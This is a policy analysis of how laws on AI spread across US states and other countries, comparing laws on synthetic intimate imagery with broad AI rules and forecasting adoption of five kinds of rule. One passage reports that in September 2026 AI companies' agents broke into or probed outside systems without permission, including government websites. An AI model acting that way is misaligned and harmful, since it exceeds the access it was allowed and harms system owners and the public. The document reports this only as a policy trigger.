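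Adoption by a neighbour or by a state with similar politics made no significant difference. Nor did either affect which legislatures introduced AI bills to a significant degree, and a further test of how far bills advanced gave largely similar results. These results are weak evidence against diffusion because the model had about 15 explanatory variables and at most 27 adoptions. That is fewer than two adoptions per variable, and a common rule of thumb is ten. The laws also differed greatly. One Utah law, for example, set up a partnership between universities and businesses, so a neighbour could learn little from it about regulating facial recognition.

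A measure based on shared borders would also miss the borrowing among states that adopted frontier AI laws. New York copied California's text and Illinois drew on both, though no two of these states share a border. A future study could instead define a state's peers by its politics and its share of the AI industry, but three adopters are too few to estimate the effect of either.

Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 individual votes in 32 roll calls. They divided the bills into those that protected consumers, for example by restricting discriminatory algorithms, and the rest, many of which promoted economic growth. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for the consumer-protection bills, but votes on the other bills showed no clear division by party or ideology. Votes on AI became more partisan over time, and by the last year of the data they were more partisan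 than the average vote.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how this happened by combining a survey of state legislators with four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got 129 responses from 44 states. They found broad support in both parties for early AI laws, including some fairly strict ones. Because only about 2 percent responded, legislators who were already interested in AI may be overrepresented, although the sample resembled legislators as a whole except for a slightly higher share of Republicans.

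Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new subject partisan: how people define the problem, which tools they propose, who joins the debate, and which established policy area the subject becomes part of. They call the deliberate choice of a favourable area "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor who presents an AI bill as insurance regulation may avoid a fight that the same bill would start if presented as a matter of racial justice. Early AI bills benefited because neither party had claimed the subject and legislators listened to academics. Opportunities to avoid partisan fights narrowed as lobbying became more organised and legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it.

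The case studies covered only bills that passed, so they can show how sponsors kept both parties' support but not how often partisanship defeated a bill. Still, the idea helps to explain the difference in party support between the two kinds of AI law. States under full Republican control have enacted more deepfake laws than those under full Democratic control, whereas all three frontier laws come from Democratic states. Sponsors could present synthetic intimate imagery as a sexual crime, a subject on which both parties like to be strict. Frontier bills have no framing that appeals as easily to both parties. Their sponsors can present them as consumer protection, which tends to divide the parties, or as national security, which invites the reply that Congress should handle it.

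## The argument from this case to broader AI rules, premise by premise

The success of the laws on synthetic intimate imagery could be a reason to expect the same of broad AI rules. The simplest case for that is an argument by analogy:

1. Laws on synthetic intimate imagery spread quickly and widely.
2. Certain features of the problem, and certain mechanisms, made them do so.
3. Broad AI rules share those features and mechanisms.
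4. Broad AI rules will therefore spread quickly and widely too.

### How far the laws spread

The claim about speed is true of sharing offences. Within about six years, forty-four American states had a sharing offence covering adults. South Korea, Australia, England and the US federal government also have one, and EU members must have one by June 2027.

The list of countries may exaggerate how far these laws have spread, because people mostly study governments that passed them. The American count doesn't have this weakness, since it covers all fifty states.

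But sharing offences are the part of this legislation least like broad AI rules. Rules on companies are the most similar, and few states have any. These rules may be catching up with sharing offences. Between April and November 2026, the UK, Minnesota, the EU and Australia all passed measures against nudification tools, although an appeals court has suspended enforcement of Minnesota's. An analogy based on rules on companies therefore has about a year of evidence behind it.

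### What made them spread, and four other technology laws

The imagery laws most likely spread quickly because a cheap tool and repeated school scandals reached every legislature at once, older statutes were easy to extend, and opponents were too few or too ashamed to organise. Since the laws had all these advantages, we can't tell from their speed which ones mattered. Some other technology laws had only one or two of them, so they are a useful check on which advantages matter.

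The figures in the table are approximate. "Half" means half of the American states or, in the last row, half of the world's countries.

| Policy | First law | Adopters about six years later | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic intimate images of adults | Virginia, 2019 | 44 states | 5 or 6 |
| Notifying people of data breaches | California, 2002 | 44 states | 4 |
| Comprehensive consumer privacy | California, 2018 | 19 states | Not reached after 7 |
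| Autonomous vehicles | Nevada, 2011 | 21 states | 7 |
| National data protection acts | Sweden, 1973 | Fewer than a dozen countries | 40 |

Breach-notification laws spread as fast as the imagery laws, even though they put a duty on companies and had no older statute to extend. A scandal helped them spread, however. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their personal data. Only California then required such notices. Officials elsewhere demanded the same notices for their own residents, and more than 20 states passed laws that year. The last two states passed theirs in 2018.

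California's breach law therefore helped cause the scandal that led other states to copy it, by forcing a company to disclose a breach it could otherwise have kept quiet. The state laws on frontier AI could have a similar effect, because they also require companies to report serious incidents. But those reports go to the state rather than to the people affected, so they won't start an outcry unless someone outside government reads them.

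There were plenty of privacy scandals too, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which became public in 2018. Still, only 19 states passed the privacy laws in six years, and none did in 2025. These laws are long and technical, they affect most large businesses, and companies have fought over details such as whether individuals can sue. Most of the later states modeled their laws on Virginia's 2021 law, which businesses preferred to California's. Broad AI rules look much more like these laws than like breach notification laws.

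Laws on autonomous vehicles show that competition can also speed adoption, at least when a law is meant to attract an industry. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, use these laws to argue that states will shape American AI policy. They describe how legislators promote a new policy by pointing to rival states, particularly neighbours, and how companies use the differences between states to get favourable terms. The resulting rules vary so much that the 21 states counted as having such laws agree less than 21 states with breach laws would. Some of the 21 had laws that only defined terms or covered convoys of trucks.

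Data protection laws took decades to spread but eventually reached more than 160 countries. The EU gave other governments a practical reason to pass them, because since 1995 it has restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. An Indian or Brazilian outsourcing firm could lose European customers if its country had no such law. The EU AI Act has no equivalent restriction. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI in Europe whether or not their home country regulates AI, so those companies gain little from a similar law at home.

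These comparisons suggest that a technology law can spread quickly without involving sexual images or hated offenders. It probably does have to be short and cheap to obey, and a scandal helps a great deal. Five policies are too few to be confident of this.

### Whether broad AI rules share those causes

Most comprehensive AI laws are long, have no obvious statute to extend, and cost companies money, whereas an offence of sharing synthetic intimate images costs a law-abiding company nothing. The European Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. A company with ten such systems would therefore pay roughly €240,000 to €400,000.

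State legislators have noticed that narrow AI bills pass more easily than broad ones. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that bills covering many sectors, already rare, became rarer in 2026, while bills on particular harms multiplied. MultiState wrote in its review of 2025 that lawmakers had struggled to pass broad AI regulation but had much more success with narrow bills on deepfakes.

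Supporters of broad rules could reply that the missing ingredient, a common shock, arrived in September 2026. That month AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including American and Australian government websites. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe what followed:

- Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.
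- President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits.
- Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.
- Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.
- California's governor signed laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Congress passed none. South Korea changed its law 38 days after the uproar over sexual deepfakes began, while Congress had passed no comparable law more than 60 days after the September disclosures. Even the California laws are weak evidence of a quick response, because legislators had been working on both bills since 2025.

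The responses differed so much partly because the problem has no obvious solution. According to Braun and Gilardi, similar laws can appear independently when governments see roughly the same answer. A legislature that learns of fake nudes at a local school can add a phrase to its revenge-porn law. If it learns that an AI agent broke into a government website, it has to choose among audits, licences, liability, a pause and several other measures, and experts disagree about all of them.

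September was also a poor month for a test, because most state legislatures weren't in session. Their 2027 sessions will be a better test, and the politics have changed since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the November elections Democrats won both houses of Congress, went from 24 governorships to 30 and took full control of six more states. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. All three states with frontier laws were under full Democratic control when they passed them, so more states now resemble them in that respect.

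The claim that broad rules share these causes carries most of the weight in the argument. Suppose the claim about speed has a 95 percent chance of being true, the account of the causes 70 percent, and the claim that broad rules share those causes 20 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance that all three are true is:

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

Complete certainty about the causes would raise this only to 0.19, while an 80 percent chance that broad rules share those causes would raise it to 0.53. These numbers are only illustrations, but better research on why the imagery laws spread would do little to strengthen an analogy with rules that work so differently.

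Even if the analogy is weak, broad AI rules could still spread quickly for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, opposed earlier frontier AI bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a report by Engine, a group that represents startups. A rule may not need a sympathetic victim or a scandal to spread if its main targets support it.

### Narrow laws as a first step

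Another argument is that passing narrow laws makes broad ones easier to pass later, whether or not the two kinds of law are alike. The narrow laws might leave behind legal definitions, experienced regulators, coalitions of supporters and duties on suppliers that later laws can build on.

MultiState took a version of this view in May 2025, when it called the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a classic case of Congress building on the work of state lawmakers" and asked where else Congress would follow the states on AI. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, goes further. It reviews 276 state laws related to AI from 2023 to 2025 and argues that they reflect a growing consensus that could be a template for a federal framework.

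By Hayden's count, only 33 of the 276 laws contain rules specifically for AI developers or deployers, and those come from 12 states. Another 43 deal with budgets, such as money for AI courses at public universities. The small number of binding laws supports Hayden's point that companies don't face a chaotic patchwork of state rules. But it also makes the state laws a more limited template for Congress, which has fewer tested provisions to copy.

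Duties on suppliers are the best evidence for the first-step view. England and Minnesota both began by making it an offence to share the images, and later restricted the tools used to make them. MultiState predicted that bills in 2026 would reach beyond individual offenders to AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services. A legislature that has decided what counts as a reasonable safeguard against fake nudes could apply much the same test to voice-cloning fraud. However, neither England nor Minnesota has yet passed a broad AI law.

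Coalitions seem to extend only to closely related subjects. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Senator Ted Cruz as building on the success of the TAKE IT DOWN Act with bills on children's use of social media and chatbots. Two Democrats and another Republican co-sponsored the chatbot bill. But Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had been partners on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, still failed in their talks on AI safety in general.

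Broad AI laws have sometimes supplied the regulators for narrow ones, rather than the reverse. To enforce its ban on nudification tools, the EU relied on authorities it had already set up under the AI Act, as Köver explains. Colorado also passed its broad AI law first, in 2024, and followed it with a strong law on sexual deepfakes, SB 25-288, in 2025.

One pattern fits the first-step view surprisingly well. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, were all among the nine that had a law on synthetic intimate images of adults by the end of 2023. A random draw of three states would fall entirely within those nine only about once in 233 tries:

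(9/50) × (8/49) × (7/48) ≈ 0.0043

But all three states are large and rich, like most of the early adopters in Walker's study, so they are not a random sample. Comparing similar states that did and did not pass an early imagery law would be more informative, as would examining the drafting history of the frontier laws. If the same staff or campaigners worked on both the imagery and frontier laws, or reused provisions, that would be direct evidence that the earlier law helped the later one.

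### Narrow laws as a substitute

Narrow laws could also make broader AI bills less likely to pass, by satisfying voters who worry about AI before those bills are considered. McMahon-Howard found something similar with controversial reforms of rape law.

Legislators turned from broad bills to narrow ones in 2026, as one would expect if they were substituting one for the other. But they may have done so because they saw Colorado delay and then replace its broad law, or because they feared that Congress would override anything ambitious. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal threats may have had some effect, since 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. One legislature can also pass both kinds of law, as California's did. Its governor signed a law on companion chatbots for children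 and the laws on AI evaluators and auditors within days of each other in September 2026.

The evidence is better for substitution through bargaining in Congress. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that Congress could not block states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Blackburn's position helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the White House could also infer from it what might win her vote.

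By June 2026 the White House was negotiating such a deal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Blackburn was leading talks on a package that would override some state AI laws and enact KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act. NO FAKES would give people a federal right over AI copies of their voice and likeness. PYMNTS had earlier relayed a report that officials were considering adding it to win Blackburn's support.

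The effect on broad state rules would depend on how Congress wrote the preemption clause. If Congress blocked state AI laws in general but made an exception for child safety, the broad laws would fall and the surviving narrow laws would become a substitute for them. Blackburn's office has instead described "subject-matter" preemption, which would block state laws only on the topics in the package. That would mostly replace narrow state laws with narrow federal ones. Tennessee, for example, could lose its law on AI copies of voices, while California kept its frontier law.

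Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes the trade for a different reason. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), he argues that the child-safety and likeness bills would restrict lawful speech and that Congress should consider each on its own merits. Loesel also wants relief from state AI rules, so he objects to passing these bills in exchange for preemption, not to preemption itself.

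Substitution by bargaining is a documented plan that has not yet worked, since Congress does not appear to have passed the package. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes federal preemption as unlikely in the near term. Republicans will have less power to trade for it once the new Congress sits in January. The TAKE IT DOWN Act left state laws alone, which shows that a popular narrow bill can pass without such a trade.

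### The case for stopping at narrow laws

Some people would welcome narrow laws in place of broad ones because they think it is better to regulate one harm at a time. The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that laws should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The AIIA argued similarly when it supported Australia's federal deepfake bill. Hayden sympathises with part of this view, noting that laws on algorithmic discrimination at best restate that discrimination is illegal.

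The imagery laws partly support this position. Legislators could describe the harm precisely, which made the laws easier to draft and gave companies fairly clear notice of what to prevent. A narrow law can also bind AI companies, since Minnesota and the EU both put duties on general-purpose chatbots.

Harm-by-harm laws work less well for harms that nobody has suffered yet. Legislators fixed the law on fabricated images only after thousands of women and girls had become victims, and a government might not want to wait for that many victims of a biological attack before it acts. A company that trains a general-purpose model would also have to follow a growing number of separate rules, each with its own definitions, when a single duty to test for serious risks might be enough. Supporters of harm-by-harm laws can reply that a general duty is vague, and that vagueness favours large companies with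 many lawyers. Much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think a sudden catastrophe is, because waiting for evidence of particular harms carries little risk if a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### What the EU's Omnibus supports

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a good test of the first-step and substitution views because it both tightened a narrow rule and relaxed broad ones. Most high-risk duties will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned and a year after the ban on nudification tools. Philip Haynes, a public policy professor who wrote ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, sees this combination as part of a debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

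On the substitution view, the ban made the delay easier to defend. A member of the European Parliament who voted for weaker duties on AI in hiring could tell voters about a ban on apps that undress schoolgirls. Parliament announced both measures together when it reported the vote.

The Commission proposed the delay before anyone had added the ban, so the ban can't have caused the proposal. The ban probably wasn't decisive in Parliament's final vote either, since defeating the package would have required 183 of its 423 supporters to vote against it. It could still have mattered earlier, when negotiators were building that majority.

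The Omnibus also requires regulators to decide whether a chatbot's safeguards against misuse are adequate, a year before they enforce most of the high-risk duties. That experience could help them later, which modestly supports the first-step view, but they can gain it only because the AI Act already existed.

It is also unclear whether the delay is a step towards abandoning the broad rules. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only gained time. Stan reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. If the high-risk duties start in December 2027 as planned, the ban will have substituted for them for only 16 months. A second delay would make the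 substitution view much more convincing.

### Forecasts for five kinds of AI rule

AI rules range from narrow to broad, with several kinds in between. The more a rule resembles a sharing offence, with identifiable victims, unpopular offenders, a statute to amend, low costs and little organised opposition, the more useful the imagery laws are for predicting its future.

Laws on AI-generated child abuse material are the closest parallel to laws on synthetic intimate imagery, because they extend older bans and almost nobody defends the offenders. At least 36 states had updated their laws by July 2026. The main obstacle is constitutional, because in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual child pornography that was neither obscene nor made with real children. States have to write their laws to comply with that ruling.

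Rules on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, share some of the advantages of laws on synthetic intimate imagery when they protect minors. Two of the best-known victims, Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after long use of chatbots, and their families sued. But these rules require new statutory text, and they bind companies that can lobby against them. Hayden counts eight states with chatbot laws from 2023 to 2025. Engine reports that in 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills, and at least a dozen became law. That is far more than in any other category of AI legislation. California's new law, SB 1119, requires crisis protocols, parental controls and outside child-safety audits.

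Digital replicas are AI copies of a real person's voice or likeness, sexual or not. Many states can cover them by extending existing rights over the commercial use of a person's identity, and performers and record companies campaign for such laws. CAID names Texas, New York and Tennessee as active on the subject. Satirists and platforms have more to lose from replica laws than from laws against sharing intimate images, since most replicas are harmless and many are jokes.

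People harmed by automated decisions may never learn that software rejected them. Hayden finds 26 laws on automated decisions in 14 states, but most cover one setting, such as hiring or health insurance. California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in September 2026, is also narrow, covering only discipline and firing. Frontier safety duties are least like the imagery laws, because their main purpose is to prevent disasters that haven't happened, and a few large states can cover every major developer.

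The forecasts in the table are inferences from these similarities and precedents, not findings from any study. The cut-offs are rough judgements, and the state totals assume that Congress does not override state laws.

| Rule, most alike first | Expected speed | Likely mechanism | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI child abuse material | Very fast: nearly every state by the end of 2027 | Common shock, with amendments to older bans | Five or more states without a law at the end of 2028 |
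| Companion chatbots for minors | Fast: about 30 states by the end of 2028 | Common shock from deaths and lawsuits, then copying of early states' texts | Fewer than 20 states by then, or texts with little in common |
| Digital replicas | Moderate: about half the states by the end of 2030 | Extension of existing rights, promoted by the entertainment industry | Fewer than 15 or more than 40 states by then |
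| Automated decisions | Slow across sectors, with fewer than ten states by the end of 2030; faster for single uses such as hiring | Competition for investment holds back general laws | Ten or more states with a separate law covering several sectors by then |
| Frontier safety duties | Slow by number of states: six to ten by the end of 2028 | Emulation among Democratic states, then pressure on Congress to adopt a national version | No new state by the end of 2027, or more than 15 states by the end of 2028 |
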